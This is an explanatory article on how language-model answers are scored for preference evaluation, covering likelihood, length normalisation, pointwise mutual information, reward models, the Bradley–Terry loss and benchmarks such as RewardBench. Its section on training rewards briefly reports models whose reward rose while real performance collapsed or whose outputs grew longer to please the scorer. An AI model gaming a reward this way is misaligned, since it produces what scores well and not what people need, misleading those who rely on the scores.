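# Scoring language-model answers for preference evaluation: likelihood, mutual information and learned reward models

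## What an answer score is and how it is checked

An answer score is a number that a language model, or a system built from one, assigns to a candidate answer to a given question. Engineers use these scores to choose the best of several answers when asking a person every time would cost too much. Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A is "Ice is less dense than liquid water," and answer B is "Ice is cold, and cold things always rise to the top." A is right and B is wrong, so the scores should rank A first.

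A language model computes probabilities for any text it processes, and these can serve as a score. Many evaluations instead ask the model for a verdict in words.

### From tokens to scores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. After "Ice is less dense than liquid", the token "water" might have a probability of 0.9 and "nitrogen" a probability of 0.01. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities, here about −0.1 and −4.6, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

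A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Because answer B is longer than answer A, a plain sum is biased towards A for a reason unrelated to density.

A language model can score an existing answer without generating any text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The evaluator joins the question and answer into one sequence, runs the model once, and reads off the log-probability of each answer token. Many commercial interfaces withhold or limit log-probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so outsiders can compute these scores mainly for models with public weights.

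The score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A base model has learned only to continue text from its training corpus, so it may well follow the question about ice with the next question of a school quiz. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, which shifts its probabilities towards what an assistant would write. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) compared the two kinds in the open Qwen2.5 family, using the average log-probability per token as the score. At 7 billion parameters, the base model ranked the better answer first in 72.6% of pairs and the instruction-tuned model in 77.1%. At half a billion parameters, the figures were 61.5% and 62.5%, a difference too small to tell the two models apart.

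Three families of score recur in the literature.

A likelihood score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens given the question, sometimes divided by the answer's length. It is high for text that the model predicts well, including much that is merely common.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log-probability of the answer given the question minus the log-probability of the answer without the question. It is high when the question makes the answer much more probable, so a stock phrase that would fit anywhere scores low.

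Learned scores come from training on judgements of quality. They usually come from a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training on preferences can also give an ordinary chat model an implicit reward, which is computed by comparing its probabilities for an answer with those of the model it started from.

### Preference pairs and who labels them

Checking any of these scores requires answers whose ranking is already known. These usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The ice question, with A chosen and B rejected, is one example. The chosen and rejected labels can come from several sources.

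People are the original source of preference labels. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick one, sometimes on a scale that runs from "much better" through "about the same". Stronger language models now do much of this work at far lower cost. Rules can replace both when a program can check correctness, for example by running code or checking that a reply avoids a forbidden letter. A cruder rule marks the stronger model's answer as chosen.

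All of these appear in the two benchmarks that researchers cite most for reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 pairs in four sections, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* are unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots, chosen to keep the test separate from the evaluations that developers already optimise for.

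| Benchmark | Part | Items | What decides the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | A strong model against a weak one, or answers with far-apart ratings; people checked the order |
| RewardBench | Chat Hard | 456 | Answers with close ratings, and trick cases where the rejected answer looks good but misses the request |
| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | Refusal wins for harmful requests; a real answer wins for harmless requests with alarming words |
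| RewardBench | Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against buggy code (984), reference solutions against wrong mathematics (447) |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following | 160 | Programs check a constraint such as "answer without the letter u" |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | Majority vote over answers, then a manual check |
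| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a manual check |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | Rejected answers respond to a deliberately altered prompt |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | Handmade questions with several right answers |

RewardBench also has an optional fifth section of older test sets, which counts at half weight in its overall score. In RewardBench 2, most items set one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. Ties items can have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good score should put all seven above every wrong answer, by a gap wider than the spread among the seven.

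When the newer test appeared in mid-2025, reward models scored on average about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The top model averaged 84.1% across the six domains but scored 66.3% on precise instructions.

### Ranking accuracy and its sampling error

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a score puts the chosen answer above the rejected one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form that also covers items with several rejected answers, where an item counts as a success only if the chosen answer outscores every rejected one.

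The check uses only the order of the two answers' scores, not the size of the gap between them. Doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them would not change the result. Scoring methods can therefore be compared even if one produces log-probabilities such as −14 and another produces rewards such as 3.2. However, the check discards any information the gap carries about confidence in the ranking.

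Li draws a distinction that benchmark tables tend to blur. The quantity of interest is the probability that the score orders a random pair correctly, where the pair comes from some large population of pairs. The benchmark figure is an estimate of that probability from a finite sample. Write A for the true value, Â for the estimate and K for the number of independently drawn pairs. Each pair contributes a one or a zero, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded quantities, applies:

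P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²)

To keep the chance of an error as large as ε below δ, it is enough to have

K ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives ln(40)/0.005, or 738 pairs. An error of 0.10 requires 185 pairs and an error of 0.02 requires 4,612, because halving the error quadruples the number of pairs required.

The same formula gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way for all 2,985 RewardBench pairs, weighted equally. The margin is nearly 14 points for a subset of 100 pairs and nearly 11 for the 160 precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2. A three-point lead on one small domain is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

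The bound is cautious, since it holds whatever the true accuracy is. Li resampled the Qwen2.5 results on 5,120 pairs and found 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 1.3 points either way, against 1.9 from the formula. (That run used more pairs than the 2,985 in RewardBench's published core, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

In another respect the bound is too generous, because it assumes that the pairs are independent. RewardBench's 984 code pairs cover the same 164 programming problems in six languages. A score that ranks the answers to a problem wrongly in Java is likely to do so in Go too, so these pairs carry less information than 984 independent pairs would.

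### What more pairs cannot fix

Sampling error shrinks as the test grows. Errors in the labels do not.

People disagree with each other about which answer is better, and they also change their own minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. When they had first judged an answer only "slightly better", they kept that preference in 17 of 29 cases. The sample was small, and the comparisons concerned how an assistant uses what it remembers about a person, which is more a matter of taste than a factual question is.

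Random errors in such labels lower the accuracy a score can show in a test. Suppose each judgement is wrong at random with probability 0.2. Two sessions then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the observed rate. Measured against these labels, a score that is always right has an accuracy of 80%, and one that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Testing on more pairs would make the 74% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 90%.

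Agreement is higher in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs on legal questions, which reports about 80% on a double-blind recheck of 5% of its data. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on several older preference test sets at between 60% and 70%, also because annotators disagree, and this was one of their reasons for building pairs with a verifiable difference.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had three annotators each check 50 RewardBench items, drawn from those that the top ten models most often got wrong. Their majority verdict agreed with the benchmark's labels 98% of the time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) questions the labels in the Chat section, many of which are based on which model wrote the answer. It lists pairs whose rejected answer looks better. In one, the prompt asks for a brief description,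 which the rejected answer gives and the chosen answer pads out to a paragraph. Both findings can hold, since Chat makes up only 12% of the pairs. Still, labels that reward padding are a problem in a test of scores that may themselves favour length.

Labels from models have more systematic errors. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language-model judges agreed with people in around 70% of comparisons and with one another in around 80%. All three favoured the answer shown second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. *TaP* (2025) found a similar gap on 300 pairs, with agreement above 90% between models and near 80% between people. Models agree partly because they share biases, and a score with the same biases will look accurate when checked against their labels.

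Measured accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the sample. With the same models and scoring rule, Li found high accuracy on code and lower accuracy on refusals, safety and adversarial pairs, so an overall average depends on the mix. It also depends on how difficult the pairs are. In 100 of RewardBench's Chat pairs, one answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the other from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, whereas someone choosing among several drafts from a single model is comparing answers much closer in quality. Where preferences vary from person to person, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) stresses, there may be no single order of the two answers that is right for everyone.

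### Four uses of a score

Even a precise estimate on the right population leaves open what the score is for. Four uses are common, and they make different demands.

The oldest use of answer scores is comparing models. An evaluator can measure how much probability each model gives to known correct answers, which works even for base models that cannot yet write decent replies. Alternatively, the evaluator can apply one fixed score to the outputs of several models and average the results for each model. Errors that affect every model equally don't alter this comparison, but a bias toward one model's style can change which model ranks highest.

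Ranking candidate answers is a less demanding use of a score. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to one prompt and the highest-scoring answer is selected, so only the order of the answers to that prompt matters, and mostly the order at the top. Ranking accuracy tests this almost directly. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 candidate answers to prompts from seven standard evaluations, and the resulting performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

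It is harder to show that a score is suitable for selecting or labelling data. A developer who keeps the top-scoring tenth of a large collection compares answers to different prompts, but ranking accuracy only tests comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If a score were ten points too high for every answer about cooking, its ranking accuracy would not change, but the selection could contain far too many of those answers. When the score is used to label preferences instead, its errors become part of the next model's training data.

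The most demanding use of a score is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training writes answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well, including answers unlike any in the benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) reports two training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter model, each supervised by a different judge model. The judges had comparable benchmark accuracy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with one judge kept improving on outside tests, but with the other judge its performance collapsed.

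*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) attributed part of the problem to length: a 7-billion-parameter reward model drove the trained model towards longer outputs, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much steadier. When Malik and colleagues trained with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similarly good results if the reward model and the model being trained shared a lineage and the training prompts matched. Otherwise, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

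Shang and colleagues offer a reason why accuracy predicts so little here. It counts every misranked pair as equally bad, but an error on an answer that the model almost never writes hardly affects training. Some errors even help, because giving a mediocre answer too low a reward can stop the model from settling on it. Their proofs cover a simplified setting with a single prompt. In experiments on real language models, weighting errors by their likely harm usually made ranking accuracy correlate better with the results of training than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

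## How log-likelihood and mutual information score an answer

To score answers by likelihood or mutual information, an evaluator needs a language model whose token probabilities they can read, but no human judgements. For example, suppose someone asks, "What should I do about a mild headache?", and there are four candidate answers. Answer A is "Rest." Answer B says that it depends and to ask a doctor, which would suit almost any medical question. Answer C gives specific advice about water and a painkiller. Answer D only restates the question.

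| Answer | Tokens | Log p given the question | Mean per token | Log p without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Rest." | 2 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −8.0 | 3.0 |
| B: generic | 16 | −16.0 | −1.0 | −24.0 | 8.0 |
| C: specific advice | 12 | −21.6 | −1.8 | −45.6 | 24.0 |
| D: echo | 8 | −20.0 | −2.5 | −50.0 | 30.0 |

Most people would want C, but A has the highest sum, B has the highest mean, and C has the highest PMI only if D is not a candidate.

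### The sum over tokens

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of an answer into one factor per token. For a question q and an answer of two tokens,

P(a₁, a₂ | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁)

A third token multiplies the result by one more factor, its probability given everything before it. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, the same model can therefore assign a probability to a text of any length. Taking logarithms gives the sequence log-likelihood of an answer with n tokens:

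log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Adding a token can never raise the sum of log-probabilities. Replies that begin "Rest in a dark room" are a subset of the replies that begin "Rest", so they cannot be more probable. Evaluators can reduce this advantage for short replies by also counting the token that marks the end of a reply. If the model gives a low probability to stopping after one word, that token lowers the score of "Rest" a lot and the score of a finished paragraph very little.

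In the example, A has the highest sum although its tokens have a typical probability of only 0.08. To match that sum, C's 12 tokens would need a typical probability of 0.66. The model also splits probability between C and every other wording of the same advice, which matters most in multiple-choice tests.

In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this bias in recommender systems where a language model recommends a product by writing out its title. They sorted the products into five groups by title length, each accounting for an equal share of the correct recommendations. When the score was the plain sum, the systems recommended products with short titles far too often.

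The sum assumes that tokenising the question and answer separately gives the same tokens as tokenising them together. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenisers do not guarantee this. A space left at the end of "Answer: " can produce an unusual split, so their evaluation software moves that space to the start of the answer.

### Dividing by length

The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised log-likelihood. *LUMOS* (2026), a recent method for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, uses it in exponentiated form:

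P_norm(a | q) = exp( log P(a | q) / n )

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.37 for answer B and 0.08 for answer A. Its reciprocal is called perplexity.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty for extra tokens, but it also lets an answer gain from them. An added token raises the mean whenever its log-probability is above the mean so far. For example, adding a stock closing phrase of five tokens at −0.2 each to C lowers the sum from −21.6 to −22.6 but raises the mean from −1.80 to −1.33, even though the phrase doesn't improve the advice.

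Some systems divide the sum of log-probabilities by n raised to a power α, where α = 0 gives the sum itself and α = 1 gives the mean. In the headache example, A ranks first when α is below about 0.56, and B ranks first above that. C never ranks first at any α, because B has both a higher sum and more tokens.

With real token probabilities, this scheme tends to favor longer answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that log-probabilities in generated text rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, so a longer response contains a larger share of tokens that are easy to predict.

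Mean log-probability also depends on how a text is divided into steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 20 worked solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and selected five per problem with four common rules, including the highest mean log-probability. All four rules selected solutions with longer reasoning steps, while total solution length had a much weaker effect. The proposed explanation is that the first token of a step is hard to predict, because the reasoning could branch there, and a longer step averages that token's low log-probability over more tokens.

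Their examples suggest this is only part of the explanation. An eight-token step beginning "But again" had a mean of −2.15, and a 67-token step with the same opening had a mean of −0.41. Removing the first token from each changes the means to about −1.51 and −0.33, which narrows the gap by only a third, so the later tokens of the long step were also much easier to predict.

Li, Yang and colleagues found that dividing by length replaced their systems' bias toward short product titles with a bias toward long ones. These systems allow only tokens that could continue a real title in the catalogue. After the first few words there may be only one such token, which has a probability near 1 and so raises the mean. They instead measure length by the number of choices available at each token, so that a token with no alternatives adds nothing to the length. This requires a list of all possible answers,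 which open-ended questions don't have.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives two models the same divisor for the same answer, even if they split it into different numbers of tokens. Biderman and colleagues include this version in their software as a standard option. Predictable text still raises the score, and long words raise it more, because a familiar word such as "information" may be one easy token but adds 11 bytes to the divisor. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plotted total log-likelihood and the byte-normalised score against answer length on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. The total log-likelihood fell as answers grew longer, and the byte-normalised score was still visibly correlated with length.

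### Subtracting the answer's probability without the question

Answer B has the best mean because its words are likely after almost any medical question. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in a neural network trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. The network's top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know.", with a mean log-probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five." Four stock replies made up 32% of everything it generated on a film-dialogue test.

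They kept the training as it was but chose replies by pointwise mutual information instead of likelihood:

PMI(q; a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a)

PMI is positive if the question makes the answer more probable, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the answer less probable. The average PMI over pairs drawn from their joint distribution equals the mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*. Mutual information is never negative, although the PMI of a single pair can be.

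In the headache example, B's log-probability is −16.0 with the question and −24.0 without it, so its PMI is 8.0. C's log-probability is −21.6 with the question and −45.6 without it, so its PMI is 24.0, the highest among A, B and C.

The subtraction removes credit for good writing as well as for blandness. If a typing error lowers both log-probabilities by 10, the PMI does not change. Li, Galley and colleagues found that their system selected ungrammatical replies. They therefore multiplied the subtracted term by a weight λ, applied that term only to the first few words of a reply, and added a bonus for length.

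A second version of their system generated a list of likely replies, then reranked it. On Twitter conversations, this raised the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to total words generated from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred its replies to the original system's by a modest margin, though their instructions were to favour specific replies over generic ones. According to the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), reranking often reduces blandness without eliminating it, because the candidate list is itself rather bland.

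Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is still used to score dialogue. *PMIScore* (2026) uses the PMI between a conversation and the next reply to measure engagement, and estimates it by comparing real replies with random replies from other conversations.

### Guessing the question from the answer

Bayes' theorem gives a second form of PMI, which explains why D scores so well. The joint probability of a question and an answer can be split in two ways:

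P(q) × P(a | q) = P(a) × P(q | a)

Dividing both sides by P(q) × P(a) and taking logarithms gives

log P(a | q) − log P(a) = log P(q | a) − log P(q)

For a given question, log P(q) is the same for every answer, so ranking answers by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by log P(q | a). *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) calls this scoring by premise. The top-ranked answer is the one that makes the question most likely.

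"Rest." could be a reply to hundreds of questions. Specific advice on headaches makes the question much easier to infer, and an echo makes it easier still because it nearly repeats the question. D, the echo, therefore has a PMI of 30.0 even though it offers no help. PMI measures how closely two texts are related, so an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of the right painkiller can also have a high PMI.

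Changing the weight λ does not solve this. D is more probable than C given the question and less probable without it, so D stays ahead of C for every λ between 0 and 1. A length bonus can help, but the ranking is sensitive to its size. With λ at 0.5, D ranks first with a bonus of 0.9 per token, C with 1.1, and B with 1.4.

Evaluators often tune such weights. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026), for example, combines PMI, likelihood and a length term in one score and chooses the weights separately for each language and task. Weights that have to change with the task are convenient for running a benchmark, but they give little guidance on how to score a new kind of question.

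The two forms of PMI are equal if all four probabilities come from one consistent joint distribution, but a language model's estimates need not meet that condition. The model computes P(a | q) from text in which the question comes first, and P(q | a) from text in which the answer comes first, an order that may be rare in its training data.

*CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates the resulting contradiction with a two-word text in which each word is "yes" or "no". One set of estimates might give the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first word the same probability if the second is "yes". The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.81. Estimates made in the other order, for the first word and then for the second given the first, might both be 0.1, which gives the same text a probability of 0.01.

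*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under a true distribution, a text has the same perplexity regardless of the order in which its tokens are predicted, and cites several studies that report differences in real models. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Bayes' rule directly, using probabilities that models stated in words. GPT-4 answered sets of four related forecasting questions, which give two ways to calculate the same joint probability. The two results differed by more than 0.04 in 59% of cases at the model's most deterministic setting. Both the model and the method are now dated, and stated forecasts are not the same as token probabilities.

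An evaluator therefore has to choose which text to predict from the other, and the choice can affect the ranking. Li, Galley and colleagues trained a second network to predict messages from replies. Xu and colleagues score a peer review by how much it raises the probability of another reviewer's report on the same paper, so the model always conditions on the review being scored.

That arrangement avoids a separate estimate of how common the candidate is, but it can still score generic text above an expert's. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) applied the method of Xu and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter model, to summaries of what programming students understood. Each student had one summary from an expert teacher and one generic enough to fit anyone. Guessing would pick the expert summary in 50% of comparisons, but the method scored it higher in only 27% when the target was code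 the teacher had seen, and in 18% when it was code the student wrote later.

### Rare answers and long answers

Since log P(a | q) is at most zero, PMI has an upper limit:

PMI(q; a) ≤ −log P(a)

Rarer answers have a higher maximum score. "Rest." could score at most 8.0, even if the model were certain of it, while C could reach 45.6 and D 50.0. A short, common answer may therefore be unable to outscore a rare one, even when it is exactly right.

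Woodrow and Piech used data from an old psychology experiment in which people saw a word and gave the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% of people answered "push", which made up 0.05% of all responses in the experiment. The PMI of the pair is 7.54, just under the limit of 7.60 for a word that rare. A word that made up 5% of all responses could not score above 3.0, however strong the association.

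Across that dataset, the variance of the responses' log-probabilities was 3.9 times as large without the cue as with it. A ranking based only on how common each response was had a correlation of 0.86 with the true PMI ranking. On a dataset with three possible labels, the correlation was −0.03. So if candidates differ widely in rarity, a PMI ranking may largely be a ranking by rarity, and errors in estimating rarity will distort it.

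Woodrow and Piech could measure that distortion because they had the true frequencies from the human data. Their own method prompts a chat model to state the probabilities. With Claude Sonnet 4, its estimates correlated at 0.70 with true PMI on the word associations. Replacing the model's stated probabilities with the true frequencies raised the correlation to 0.88.

Long answers are usually rare as exact strings, so the limit on PMI tends to rise with length. The score itself can grow too, as a token-by-token version shows:

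PMI(q; a) = Σᵢ [ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) − log P(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ]

A word raises an answer's PMI only if the question makes that word more likely, so filler that is equally likely with and without the question adds nothing. An answer with four relevant points therefore tends to outscore an answer with one, even if the person needed only one. The score usually grows more slowly as the answer gets longer, because the opening words reveal the topic. Once "painkiller" has appeared, "headache" is fairly likely even without the question. In theory, PMI also equals log P(q | a) − log P(q), so if the probabilities are consistent, the score can never exceed −log P(q), however long the answer.

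Dividing PMI by the number of tokens gives 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 2.0 for C and 3.75 for D. The echo, D, still scores highest, followed by C.

### What stands in for no question

Computing log P(a) requires some text, or at least a starting token, in place of the question. Biderman and colleagues list three options: an empty string, the special token that begins a document, and a placeholder such as "Answer:". The choice changes some candidates' scores more than others'. For example, a medical sentence is unlikely to start a document, but "Rest." might well follow "Answer:".

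Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's unconditional probability "vary wildly". They noted that the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they used had not learned to assign probabilities to isolated excerpts, and that many answers are extremely rare on the web. They therefore conditioned the estimate on a short piece of text that identifies the task. For the premise "The bar closed because" and the answer "it was 3 AM.", this text is just the word "because". The subtracted term then measures how likely the answer is as a cause of something, rather than as the beginning of an arbitrary web page.

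This is a case of conditional PMI, in which both terms include a shared context z:

PMI(q; a | z) = log P(a | q, z) − log P(a | z)

Including the same context in both terms removes credit for anything that context already makes predictable. Xu and colleagues include a synopsis of the paper under review, such as its abstract, in both terms, so that a peer review gets credit for what it adds beyond the synopsis rather than for being on the right subject.

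The same device could correct for the echo in the headache example. Suppose z is the heading "Advice on headaches" and, again with invented numbers, it raises the log-probability of C without the question from −45.6 to −34.0 and that of D from −50.0 to −28.0. If the log-probabilities given the question stay the same, C's conditional PMI is 12.4 and D's is 8.0, so C ranks above D. This happens because the heading makes the topic of headaches predictable, and D contains little else. With a vaguer heading, such as "Medical advice", D might still rank above C.

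A richer context can also remove too much from the score. If z already contained the advice in C, C would score close to zero, however useful it was to the person asking. The evaluator has to decide which information counts as given, because the formula doesn't specify it.

Practical versions often also depart from the definition by dividing log-likelihoods by text length. *C-PMI* (Ren, Sidhu and colleagues, 2023) rates chatbot replies with a conditional PMI between the earlier conversation and the reply, given a follow-up remark such as "That's really interesting!" Its formula combines the log-likelihoods of four texts, each divided by its own length. Because of this division, the four terms no longer add up to an exact log-ratio of probabilities, so the properties derived above do not strictly apply. The score still improved on the likelihood-based score it replaced, with an average rank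 correlation with human ratings of 0.24 against 0.15 over eight qualities. When Ren and colleagues averaged in a version with the reply placed before the conversation, the correlation fell to 0.23. They suspect that the unnatural order made the model's probability estimates worse.

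## How a reward model learns a score

Labelled answers give a reward model information about what people prefer. Neither term in PMI contains this information, so PMI cannot separate good advice from bad. Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions, replace its last layer, and train it on preference pairs until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

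### From a hidden representation to a number

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues divide a language model into two parts. The first is a large neural network that turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The second is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the hidden representation by that token's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

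A reward model keeps the network and replaces the matrix with a single row of weights u, called a scalar head. Its score for a question q and an answer a is

r(q, a) = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_D h_D

where h is the hidden representation, with D entries, at the last token of the answer. The network reads from left to right, so only the last position takes in the whole answer.

The headache question again serves as an example, this time with a three-entry representation and a head of (0.4, 0.6, 0.8). If answer C, the specific advice, has the representation (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), its score is 0.2 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.2. If answer B, the generic advice, has the representation (1.0, −1.0, 0.5), its score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.2. The calculation does not use the answer's own probability, so a rare wording does not in itself lower the score.

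OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model had 6 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter version could be unstable. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) still describes a scalar head as the common design.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

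People label pairs, while the head produces single scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the modern form by writing each strength as e^r, which gives

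P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For scores of 1.2 and 0.2 the strengths are 3.32 and 1.22, so the model predicts that people prefer C with probability 3.32/4.54, or 0.73. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the preference that the annotator actually expressed:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the annotator chose C, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31.

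| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Pull towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which is one minus the predicted probability. Misranked pairs therefore have the most influence on training. The slope never reaches zero, and developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

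If many people judge the same pair and 73% of them prefer C, the average loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better they think it is. An answer that everyone finds slightly better should get a very wide gap, while one that two-thirds of people find far better should get a gap of only 0.69.

Some datasets also record the strength of each preference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators mark the winner as slightly better (m = 1), better (2) or much better (3), then compared two losses that use m. The margin loss, −log σ(gap − m), subtracts m from the gap. The scaled loss, −m log σ(gap), multiplies the ordinary loss by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data. With a gap of 1.0 and a "much better" label, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled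 loss is 0.94. The model trained with the scaled loss scored slightly higher on RewardBench, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used that loss again for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

Labellers can also rank more than two answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together solved this. In a test that split the labellers into five groups and left one out of training, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

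### A score with no fixed zero

Adding 6 to both headache scores gives 7.2 and 6.2. The gap is still 1.0, so the predicted probability and the loss do not change. Adding a different constant for each question would not change the loss either, because the loss depends only on score gaps between answers to the same question.

Suppose the two answers about floating ice score 7.2 and 6.2, while the two about headaches score 1.2 and 0.2. The wrong answer about ice outscores the good advice on headaches by 5.0, although no label supports that order. The same network scores the answers to every prompt, so similar questions may well end up with similar offsets, but the loss does not require this.

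InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues describe a similar shift as standard. Subtracting one constant from every score moves the whole scale but doesn't change the offsets between questions.

### Learning from ratings

A regression reward model learns from absolute ratings, so its scale has a fixed zero. Wang and colleagues trained one that predicts separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each of which annotators had rated on a five-point scale. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and rating. If the annotator gives C a helpfulness of 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. Adding a constant to every prediction would change the loss.

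A predicted score of 3 is intended to mean the same thing for every question, which helps developers select the best answers from a large mixed collection. Annotators can also rate an answer without seeing another one. If each attribute is scored separately, developers can see whether an answer scored well for being correct or for being wordy.

Training a reward model by regression on ratings depends on raters using the scale in the same way. Suppose a strict rater gives answer C a 2 and answer B a 1, while a lenient rater gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer C by one point, so a Bradley–Terry model would get the same label from each. But a regression model would get conflicting targets and do best by predicting the averages, 3 for C and 2 for B.

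A coarse scale also hides differences. When two answers in Wang and colleagues' data had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But preference labels are not necessarily more reliable than ratings. Agreement on the raw preference labels was only 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Keeping the most similar labels raises agreement by construction, so 0.878 reflects the filtering more than the annotators' consistency. Reward models trained on the two kinds of label scored similarly on RewardBench.

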